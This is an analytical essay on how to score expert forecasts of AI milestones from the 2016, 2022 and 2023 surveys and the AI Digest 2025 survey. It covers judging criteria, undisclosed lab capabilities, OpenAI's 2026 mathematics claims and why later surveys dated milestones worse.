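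If he was right about GPT-4, his published "no" is correct under his rule but wrong under the survey's definition, because a lab that already has a working model can produce one within a year. In that case, the essay milestone failed only because OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March instead of February.

Moving the deadline to mid-March would have changed the essay verdict to "yes" and worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.24. The forecasts would have stayed the same, because none of the experts' dates falls in the extra weeks. Much of the worsening comes from Levermore's rounding. The experts' 50% date for the essay was seven years out, in mid-2023, and GPT-4 arrived close to it, but Levermore recorded their forecast as 10%. A straight line between their dates would have given 38%, and the "yes" would then have worsened the score by less than 0.01 (own calculation).

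Levermore had a good reason to keep to his deadline. Developers announce new successes but rarely announce that a system still can't do something. A judge who reopens the verdicts after each announcement will therefore change "no" to "yes" much more often than the reverse. To avoid this bias, the judge has to set a new cut-off and reconsider every milestone and forecast at that date, work Levermore did not want to repeat.

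The same issue now affects the ten-year forecasts, which fell due in mid-2026. A judge can already confirm any that a developer has publicly met, but under the extra-year reading cannot finally reject the others before mid-2027. If AI writes a top-forty song in March 2027, the song will be on time only under that reading.

Many verdicts are therefore still provisional. Counting every unmet milestone as a miss now would probably make the experts look too optimistic, because most of their 50% dates had arrived by mid-2026. Under the buildable reading, a judge can reach a verdict without waiting for a demonstration, but has to estimate whether the milestone could be met.

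### Reducing the judge's discretion

The most direct remedy is to set the criteria before anyone makes a forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is precise enough to check and the observations are comparable. For StarCraft, this would mean naming the opponents, the number of games, the speed limit and what the program may see. The drawback is that forecasters then predict the result of one particular contest, which may not reflect the broader ability the organisers wanted to know about.

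Detailed criteria can also fail in practice. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a language model resolved forecasting questions, and an expert forecaster who checked a random 100 of the results found four wrong. The paper also describes three cases in which the necessary data were unavailable, once because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection and twice because the sources named in the question did not publish them.

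The expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully. At that rate, a judge could check all 32 milestones in about seven hours (own calculation), though vague tasks such as explaining game moves would surely take longer.

Using several judges would make the outcome less dependent on one person's reading of a phrase such as "the best human players". Brundage planned to do this for a 2017 forecast that AI would achieve something "really impressive" in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another. One of his tests was whether seven out of ten experts, chosen by someone else, would agree that it had. He ended up relying mainly on one specialist, who estimated what the others would think and suggested counting the forecast as a failure. Panels also have limitations: they take time to organise, a majority vote can hide disagreement about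 what the question means, and the judges can all misread the question in the same way.

Publishing the reasons for each verdict lets other people find mistakes. Levermore explained his verdicts in an appendix, and he reversed two after readers challenged them. But these corrections came after everyone had seen the score, and they covered only the milestones that readers happened to care about. Someone who wants the experts to look good or bad can choose which verdicts to dispute.

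Brundage faced a similar risk when he judged his own forecasts. He had predicted that one of the top three programs in an annual StarCraft tournament would use deep learning, but the highest-placed program that used it came fourth. He could have argued that progress on smaller parts of the game was enough, but he counted the forecast as false to avoid favouring himself. Resolving every doubtful case against the forecaster, though, makes the forecasts look worse than they were.

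Levermore suggests asking what has happened instead of what is feasible, which would be easier to analyse. This change would not remove every problem. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on measuring progress towards general AI, warns that a program can achieve a "first" by a fluke or because the criteria are loose. Its example is Racter, a simple program credited with writing a book that people found interesting only because a computer had written it.

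If a survey asked whether each milestone would happen, rather than whether it would be feasible, the Angry Birds question would be easy to resolve as "no". But the forecasts would then depend on what researchers expected labs to work on as well as on what they thought the technology could do. Future surveys could accept that trade-off, but judging the 2016 respondents on events alone would penalise them for following the survey's instructions.

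## What happens to a verdict when developers do not disclose what their systems can do?

Under the public-evidence rule, Levermore counted only what developers had shown publicly, which lets other people check each verdict. The rule undercounts what AI systems can do because a lab may manage a task and tell nobody, and a judge who then records a "no" mistakes a lack of disclosure for failure.

Levermore did not guess what labs could do in private, but he invited readers with inside knowledge to edit his figures or write to him. His range for the number of milestones met goes up to 15, which allows for five successes that he missed. The range gives a reasonable limit for working out how undisclosed successes could affect the score, but it also covers doubts about wording, so it isn't an estimate of how much labs were hiding.

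### Five hidden successes in the 2016 survey

Each hidden success would worsen the experts' score of 0.2125 by 0.025 if Levermore had recorded a forecast of 10%, and leave it unchanged if he had recorded 50%. Only four of the 22 milestones he marked as missed had a forecast of 50% (StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' training, and laundry). At least one of five hidden successes must therefore have had a forecast of 10%, which gives these limits (own calculations):

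Best case: 0.2125 + 1 × 0.025 = 0.2375

Worst case: 0.2125 + 5 × 0.025 = 0.3375

If developers had met five more milestones without disclosing them, for a total of 15 instead of ten, the score would be between about 0.24 and 0.34, depending on which five were hidden. Picking the five at random gives an average of 0.31 (own calculation).

The upper half of that range is more plausible. The best case requires labs to have hidden a StarCraft champion, an Angry Birds champion, a fast-learning Atari player and a laundry robot, although they would have had good reason to publicize all four. Unreleased language models are a more likely source of hidden successes. Levermore had recorded forecasts of 10% for the language tasks he marked as missed, such as translation and the history essay.

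Fifteen successes would also mean that the experts' total, the best part of their record, was much too low rather than nearly correct. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance would have scored 0.28 (own calculation), and whether the experts beat even that would depend on which milestones the labs had reached but not disclosed.

With straight-line forecasts in place of Levermore's rounded ones, these limits become 0.20 and 0.35 (own calculation), because the experts' forecast for Angry Birds rises to 80% and a hidden success there would improve their score. Their total would still be far too low. Secrecy can therefore make forecasters look well calibrated when they were really too slow, and no one could tell from the public record alone.

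### Results that developers keep private or publish late

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In 12 interviews, researchers said releasing such a system would help competitors, and in ten they said a company might get more value from using scarce computing power for its own research.

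Companies also face pressure to disclose. Researchers in ten of the interviews pointed out that companies need revenue and investment, and some mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting. The interviewers invited 182 people but ended up with a small sample, which may be unusual. A company that keeps a model for internal use can also still publish what the model has done.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI had begun training only on 28 August. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the company described this model as more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship public model.

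The model was still unreleased in early October. Outsiders had seen some of its mathematics but could not test it on anything else. For example, a judge who wanted to know whether AI could find and patch a security flaw would have had to rely on tests of weaker models. This private capability is documented only because OpenAI chose to reveal part of it, and outsiders have no record of capabilities that a company hides completely.

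The same model is also an example of late disclosure. OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which problems or when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published the papers on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

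A judge with a cut-off of 30 September would have had only a company's word for the results, with no proofs to examine. Under the public-evidence rule, the judge would have counted those problems as unsolved, even if every proof later turned out to be correct. A fifteen-day delay can therefore change a verdict if the deadline falls within it.

### Tests that nobody has run

Sometimes the evidence is missing because nobody has run the relevant test, not because the developer is hiding anything. One example comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Respondents predicted the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

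The survey update *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) noted that nobody had published a Cybench score for OpenAI's o3 model by May 2025. On OpenAI's own set of hacking tasks, o3 had scored 58% and an earlier model, o1, had scored 23%, so Binksmith and his co-authors reasonably expected o3 to beat o1 on Cybench too. But they couldn't convert those results into a Cybench score, so they had no number to record.

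A judge can easily mistake a missing test for a failed one. For a milestone such as folding laundry, "no system has done it" might mean that several labs tried and failed, or that no one has compared the best available robot with a shop employee.

### Claims without independent checking

The public-evidence rule can also make a count too high, because a company can publish a claim that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI acknowledged that it had verified some results more thoroughly than others, and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

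OpenAI also released versions of many of the papers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, if the formal statement matches the original problem. The Navier–Stokes proof also has a Lean version. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof to be technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read.

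A correct proof does not show how much of the work the AI did. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His objection matters for scoring forecasts because milestones concern what AI can do, and a proof that depended on expert guidance would be weaker evidence of that than one the model found alone.

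News reports don't resolve the uncertainty. Engadget reported that the independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had confirmed the results, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. A judge who read only one article could reach a verdict that the other would not support.

An earlier episode shows how a false "yes" could arise. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some of his colleagues repeated the claim. The mathematician who runs the website listing these problems said that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the staff withdrew the claim.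 A judge whose cut-off fell between the announcement and the retraction might still have counted it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The Cybench question was one of about a dozen in the AI Digest survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Unlike in the AI Impacts surveys, its questions were mainly about published figures, such as test scores and revenue. Resolving them doesn't require judging what is feasible, but it depends heavily on what companies and evaluators report.

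The survey had 421 respondents, mostly recruited by AI Digest through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. It reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. The group was therefore less experienced than a typical group of researchers and expected human-level AI sooner.

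Five questions asked for the best score on tests related to AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, on which 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.
- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real software problems.
- Cybench contains the hacking tasks.
- OSWorld tests simple work on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.
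- FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

Four more were about the danger levels OpenAI assigns to its models. Another was about annualised revenue, which is a month's revenue multiplied by 12, and the last used a Gallup poll on the most important problem facing the United States.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure when respondents answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
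|---|---|---|---|
| Best RE-Bench score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best Cybench score | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Best OSWorld score | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best FrontierMath score | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI reports at least Medium cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI reports at least High risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
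| OpenAI reports at least High persuasion risk | Medium | 40% chance | Void |
| OpenAI reports at least Medium model-autonomy risk | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents did well at predicting scores on tests of AI ability. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. The respondents were less accurate about the wider effects of AI, expecting only about half of the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern.

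Respondents' stated uncertainty was also more accurate for the five tests than for revenue. They could add an 80% interval, a range that should contain the outcome four times out of five. Between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome for the tests, compared with 58% for revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as people who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant.

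On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because these errors offset each other.

### Outcomes that depended on disclosure

In the questions about OpenAI's danger levels, respondents forecast what the company would report, so undisclosed abilities could not make the recorded outcome wrong. But OpenAI changed the scale in April 2025. The new version of its safety framework no longer covered persuasion, so the survey's organisers had to void the persuasion question. The median forecast on that question was 40%, which can no longer be checked against an outcome.

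The organisers also expected to void the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the new framework's category for this area covered only biological and chemical capabilities. The final verdict was still "yes" because, Epoch AI explains, GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard for High risk, which included giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. That reading is sensible, though a stricter judge could have voided the question, as planned in May.

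This choice had a large effect on the respondents' Brier score for the danger levels. With the three verdicts as published, the median forecasts score

[(1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.65)²] / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Without the question on chemical and other weapons, they score 0.14 (own calculations). Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but the example shows that a judge can change a score considerably by deciding which questions to void.

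The RE-Bench result is less precise than it looks. Respondents were asked to forecast the best score on all seven tasks, but the published 1.13 covers only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of them. Its average over all seven would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two, and 1.53 if those were the two tasks with the highest estimated maximums and it had reached both (own calculations). Neither extreme is likely, but the close match with the forecast of 1.1 could easily be luck. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast was too low.

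After Epoch AI wrote its analysis, the best AI score published for OSWorld was revised from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revision increased the respondents' error from about 6 points to 13. It also put the AI score above the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved on the original test, but that comparison is weak because OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

The change in tasks had already made the question hard to judge. Eli Lifland, commenting on a matching Manifold prediction market, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, regretted that the test's developers no longer reported scores on the original version. He said he would ask them for one and, if that failed, either make a best guess or void the question. Another commenter pointed out that switching to the new version raised one model's score and lowered another's, so no simple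 correction would have worked.

Lifland was in charge of the survey's resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, but several of his colleagues competed under their own names. This meant that someone close to the contest was deciding whether to estimate, accept or void results that evaluators had not reported properly, although there is no sign that this influenced a verdict.

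Respondents forecasting Cybench scores made too much allowance for secrecy, which is the opposite risk from the one in the 2016 survey. The median forecast was 62%, but companies reported scores of up to 82%. Many respondents thought companies would prefer not to publish a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking skills and bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI bases this explanation on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, so it may not hold for the rest.

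Poor information also contributed to the miss. The organisers told respondents that the best existing score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point improvement from 45%, they would have forecast 72% (own calculation), which is still ten points too low.

The revenue question had a similar problem. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion included an estimate for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI now puts the combined figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If revenue had grown from the corrected figure at the rate the median forecast implied, it would have reached about $22 billion (own calculation). Out-of-date information therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

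### How a judge can allow for missing evidence

Delaying the verdict helps most when a developer discloses a result late. A judge who had waited two weeks past a deadline of 30 September 2026 would have seen OpenAI's mathematics papers, and would have known from the 21 September announcement that the results came before the deadline. The judge needs to count only results achieved by the deadline, or the extra weeks just extend it. Waiting also gives outsiders time to find mistakes, as they did with the Erdős claim, but it doesn't help when a company never publishes a result.

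Giving a range of verdicts is more honest than a single count, but the range may be too wide to be useful. A score between 0.24 and 0.34 leaves open whether the experts did slightly better or much worse than someone answering 50% every time. A judge can narrow the range by estimating how likely it is that a lab has met each milestone in private. If that probability is q and the forecast was p, the milestone adds on average

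q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

to the sum of squared gaps. Suppose a judge gives each of the 22 missed milestones in the 2016 survey a 10% chance of having been met in secret. That amounts to about two hidden successes, and the experts' expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.26 (own calculation). The weakness is that q is itself a guess, and the available evidence says little about whether 10% is reasonable.

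Private reports from insiders could replace some of that guesswork, and Levermore asked for them. But readers can't check a verdict that rests on a confidential message, so relying on such messages gives up the main advantage of the public-evidence rule. Employees who write in may be breaking a contract, and insiders are probably more likely to report successes than failures. Such reports seem more useful for widening or narrowing a range than for changing a "no" to a "yes".

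Outside evaluators offer the best protection against missing tests and unchecked claims. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own evaluation gave o3 about 25%, while the highest score Epoch AI measured was 18.7%. The survey used the company's figure for the start of the year and one from Epoch AI for the end, so it slightly understated progress. Using the same evaluator for both figures would have avoided this. Evaluators still need access to the models and enough time to run the whole test. They also need readers to notice the results, and readers missed the 45% on Cybench.

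When a company won't release a model, fuller disclosure can partly substitute for access to it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI have urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to give details of the model, the prompts and the computing power used. In October OpenAI published summaries of its unreleased model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted, but it withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. A judge could use the prompts to see how much help the model had received, but would need access to the model to test whether it could repeat the results.

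## Which milestones have been met by late 2026, and did later surveys date them better?

Levermore and Alexander both judged the 32 milestones in 2023, so their verdicts give only a minimum for how many had been met by mid-2026, ten years after the 2016 survey. The clearest new evidence since 2023 comes from mathematics, where AI has produced work that the 2016 respondents expected around the middle of the century.

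The later surveys did not reliably date milestones better than the first. The 2022 respondents had seen six more years of progress than the 2016 respondents, but they gave worse dates for nearly every milestone that AI had reached by 2023, though they did much better on mathematics.

### The ten-year mark

In the pooled dates that Grace and colleagues list, the 2016 respondents gave 20 milestones at least an even chance of being met within ten years. These include poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft, both Atari tasks, laundry, LEGO, phone banking, simple Python code, the history essay, and most of the tasks involving speech, translation or answering questions.

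By 2023 AI had reached nine of those 20 milestones, if the essay counts. It had also reached two of the 12 that respondents expected later: showing a filmed scene from a new angle and explaining game moves (own calculation from the two sets of verdicts).

Nine out of 20 looks poor, but the respondents did not predict 20 successes. More than half of the 20 had pooled dates at least eight years away, so their chance of being feasible at ten years was only a little above 50%. If the average chance was about 60% for the 20, 40% for the nine milestones with dates between 10 and 18 years away, and 15% for the three with dates more than 30 years away, the expected number is

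20 × 60% + 9 × 40% + 3 × 15% ≈ 16 (own rough estimate).

The forecast total would therefore have been about right if AI had reached roughly five more milestones between 2023 and mid-2026. Three are plausible candidates because they resemble things AI learned early: translating as well as a bilingual amateur, reading aloud like a voice actor, and imitating a particular artist's songs. Each would still need a proper comparison with people before a judge could count it.

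### Ten milestones from the 2016 list

The table gives verdicts for ten milestones. The 2016 and 2022 medians are those Alexander used. The pooled dates come from Grace and colleagues' figures, counted from June 2016 (own calculation).

| Milestone and key wording | 2016 median | 2016 pooled | 2022 median | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | Met |
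| Write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for algorithms like quicksort | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | Levermore and Alexander both accept it, and Alexander dates it to 2021 | Met |
| Transcribe speech with "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 | Met |
| Give good answers to questions with "no definite correct answers" | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 | Met |
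| Write a school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023 | Met |
| Perform "as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | OpenAI's unreleased model proved much harder results in 2026 | Probably met |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove" publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026 | Disputed |
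| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 | Levermore and Alexander both said no | Not met as of 2023 |
| "Beat the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 | Levermore and Alexander both said no | Not met as of 2023 |
| Compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a complete audio file | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | Levermore and Alexander both said no | Not met as of 2023 |

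The two 2016 columns sometimes differ by several years. Only the pooled dates include the fixed-years answers, and pooling involves judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

The difference matters for the history essay, Alexander's most striking example of a good forecast. He counts the milestone as met in 2023, which was the 2016 survey's median. The pooled date from the same survey was 2026, three years too late, so how accurate the respondents look depends on how their answers are summarised.

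#### Mathematics

The 2016 respondents' dates for mathematics now look decades too late. Progress was fast even after the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues describe how a major annual report on AI found in April 2024 that AI still trailed people at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of research papers written by its unreleased model, along with the proof about the equations for fluid flow.

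This evidence is indirect for the Putnam contest. Putnam problems have known solutions, and strong undergraduates solve some of them in an afternoon. A lab whose model can settle mathematical questions that have been open for decades could very probably match the best entrants within a year.

Selection is the weak point in that inference. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, or roughly one for every 11 problems (own calculation), whereas a Putnam contestant can't choose which problems to hand in. But open research problems are much harder than contest problems, so a system could have a low success rate on them and still have a very high one on the Putnam.

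The deadline is also a problem, because OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026, about two months after the ten-year mark. If the milestone had to be demonstrated by the deadline, the model's proofs are not evidence that the 2016 respondents were too cautious. They could count as evidence if the test is what a lab could have built within a year of the deadline, since OpenAI needed only weeks.

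The choice has a noticeable effect on the score. The median chance that respondents gave the Putnam milestone at ten years was 5%. Changing that one verdict from "no" to "yes" would worsen a Brier score for all 32 milestones by

(1 − 2 × 0.05) / 32 ≈ 0.028 (own calculation).

The milestone about publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires the AI to choose what to prove. OpenAI supplied the problems, so its papers don't show that the model can do this. Outsiders also can't yet confirm how much the model did unaided, and journals have had no time to referee the papers, which were released on 6 October. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that AI has met the milestone as fully worded, though a judge who thinks that proving the theorems is the hard part could reasonably say it has.

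#### Laundry, running and pop songs

The verdicts on laundry, the 5 km race and the top-forty song are more than three years old, so they don't show whether those milestones had been met by the ten-year mark. Judging the laundry milestone requires timing a robot against an ordinary shop worker, so a video of a robot folding shirts slowly would not be enough. The race is easier to judge because the only question is whether a robot finished ahead of elite runners.

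The song milestone is the least clear of the three. The survey's criterion was whether the song was good enough to chart, but a chart position also reflects marketing and curiosity about AI. An AI song could be good enough and never chart because no label promoted it. A hit that a person had arranged or sung would not count, because the system has to produce the whole recording.

### Milestones added in 2023

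Grace and colleagues report that forecasts gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment site and fine-tuning a language model by 2028, both milestones added in 2023. The same was true of an older milestone, imitating a popular musician's new song.

AI has probably already met the fine-tuning milestone, which involves downloading an existing model and training it further. That is routine work compared with RE-Bench's open-ended machine-learning tasks, and by the end of 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had averaged slightly better than the experts' reference solutions on five of them. If AI had met the milestone by then, it did so at least two years before 2028, although respondents may have put their 50% date earlier than 2028.

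The evidence on the payment site is weaker. AI did well on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but that test covers only repairs to existing software. Building a site from scratch requires making many parts work together and handling money safely. A well-funded lab could very likely get an AI to do this within a year. A judge could test this by asking an AI agent to build the site and then trying to buy something.

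A third addition, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, shows that the 2023 forecasts could still be far off. Grace and colleagues label it "Millennium Prize" in their chart, after the famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem, which puts their date for the solution in the 2040s at the earliest.

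OpenAI announced its proof solving one of these problems in September 2026. If the proof holds and the model found it without expert help, AI met the milestone in three years, whereas respondents had expected it to take at least twenty. They made this forecast almost a year after ChatGPT came out, so knowing about recent progress in language did not lead them to expect similar progress in mathematics.

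### The 2022 puzzle

Alexander admired the 2016 forecasts until he compared them with the 2022 forecasts. On the same questions, the 2022 respondents predicted that AI was still years away from doing several things it had already done. Their median date for the poker milestone was 2027, eight years after the poker program Pluribus came out. Their median date for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python code was 2025, though Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

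Respondents also failed to anticipate imminent progress. The survey closed on 3 August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT met five more milestones. The median forecasts had been 4.5 years for answering simple factual questions, five years for open-ended ones, ten years for questions with no settled answer, five years for sorting long lists and nine years for explaining game moves. The right answer to all five was zero years under the survey's definition of "feasible", because a lab was able to do them within a year.

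Alexander reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. The lack of late milestones isn't evidence against the respondents, because he wrote in 2023 and the earliest 50% date in that survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

Eight of the nine milestones were met before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance, which is better evidence of a problem with the forecasts. If respondents had given each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of being met by then, they would have expected only about three to be met (own calculation).

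Alexander's figure of nine is uncertain. He counts the video and transcription milestones as reached in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for 2022. Including them would bring the number to 11 and make the respondents look worse. But five of the nine depend on ChatGPT alone, so people who failed to foresee that one unusually general system would get all five wrong for the same reason.

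#### Did respondents read the questions more strictly?

A respondent who saw a task on the list that already seemed finished might assume that the question meant something harder. Some of the wording supports a strict reading. The milestone on simple factual questions requires the AI to answer "any" easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet". ChatGPT could not search the web at launch. The Python milestone requires the system to work from only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas people usually ask a chatbot for quicksort by name.

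Strictness can explain only part of the error. The 2016 respondents read the same words and gave earlier dates for most of the finished tasks. Respondents were also free to answer "zero", and Alexander says a few did. A lab that already had a good language model could have connected it to a search engine in far less than the four or five years respondents predicted.

Alexander uses the ChatGPT milestones to test this explanation. No AI had clearly met them when the survey ran, so they were not trick questions, but respondents still predicted they were years away. The test is useful but imperfect, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and some respondents may have thought it could already answer open-ended questions. Those respondents could have found the milestones as puzzling as the poker one.

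#### Had they missed recent results?

Many respondents probably didn't know about Pluribus. AI researchers specialise, and each person received four milestones at random, so a poker researcher had a one-in-eight chance of being asked about poker (own calculation). A typical answer on poker therefore came from someone in another field who may not have followed game-playing programs for years.

That explanation works less well for the milestones that ChatGPT met. Researchers outside OpenAI could not have known about an unreleased product, but they could have seen how quickly language models were improving. Language models were a prominent topic at the conferences where most of these researchers had just published. They underestimated the next few months of progress, and might have done so even if they had known every published result.

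#### Were there too few answers?

The 2016 samples were too small to date individual milestones reliably, and the 2022 survey still had at most about 90 answers per milestone, split between the two formats (own calculation). Replacing a few respondents could easily move a median from five years to seven.

But random variation would not make respondents too cautious about almost every task that AI had finished. The much larger 2023 survey provides a further check because it asked nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Across the 32 milestones in both surveys, the average 50% date was only one year earlier than in 2022. If the 2022 dates had been mostly due to sampling error, a survey several times larger should have changed them more, especially since ChatGPT came out between the two.

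#### Do people always give the same number of years?

Alexander favors the explanation that people without a detailed view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. Someone might say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but solvable. That person would give the same answer in 2016 and in 2022, even though the predicted date would move from 2022 to 2028.

Every forecast date would have moved six years later between the two surveys if respondents always thought this way, and none would have moved if they had consistent views and learned nothing new. Alexander found a median shift of three years, halfway between the two. For seven milestones the date moved by six years or more, so respondents in 2022 thought these milestones were at least as far away as respondents in 2016 had. One was poker, where the expected wait rose from three years to five even though AI had succeeded in the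 meantime.

The individual dates fit this explanation well. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten (own calculation from Alexander's tables). The milestones five years away included poker, sorting lists, laundry, LEGO and the Putnam contest, which have little in common except that they all sound difficult but possible.

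Respondents also made almost no distinction between the milestones that AI had reached by early 2023 and those it had not. The median predicted wait was five years for both groups (own calculation), whether or not the video and transcription milestones count as reached. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order.

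Respondents changed their forecasts for some tasks, so habit can't fully explain their answers. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted wait fell from 35 years to 5 for the Putnam contest, from 50 years to 15 for publishable theorems and from 30 years to 10 for a bestselling novel. Respondents seem to have revised their forecasts for tasks they had thought very distant, and to have relied on a standard answer for tasks that seemed moderately hard.

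Of the four explanations, habit accounts for the most error, though missed results probably account for much of the error on poker. Habit also makes the 2016 forecasts less impressive. If people tend to say "five to ten years" for moderately hard tasks, they will look accurate whenever AI happens to achieve many of those tasks five to ten years later. The 2022 respondents gave similar answers even though several of the tasks were already finished or months away.

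### How the later dates compare

For the 11 milestones that Alexander counted as reached, the 2016 medians missed his dates by an average of 2.6 years and the 2022 medians by 5.7 years. The 2016 median was closer for all of them except Python (own calculations).

This comparison favours the earlier survey, because it includes only tasks that AI achieved fairly soon. The 2016 dates for several other tasks had already proved too early. Respondents had expected AI to master Angry Birds and StarCraft by about 2020 and laundry by the end of 2021, and in 2022 they moved all three several years later. Those changes sensibly corrected their optimism about games and robots, but respondents made similar changes for tasks where AI had already succeeded, and so became too pessimistic about language.

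Grace and colleagues also found that most dates had moved later since 2016. Of "18 tasks asked in 2016", 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. The 2016 survey had 32 milestones, and these 18 are probably the ones the 2016 paper plotted on its timeline. Alexander's figures cover all 32, with later dates for 27 and earlier dates for five (own calculation). The five are the Putnam contest, publishable theorems, the bestselling novel, simple Python code, and translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text.

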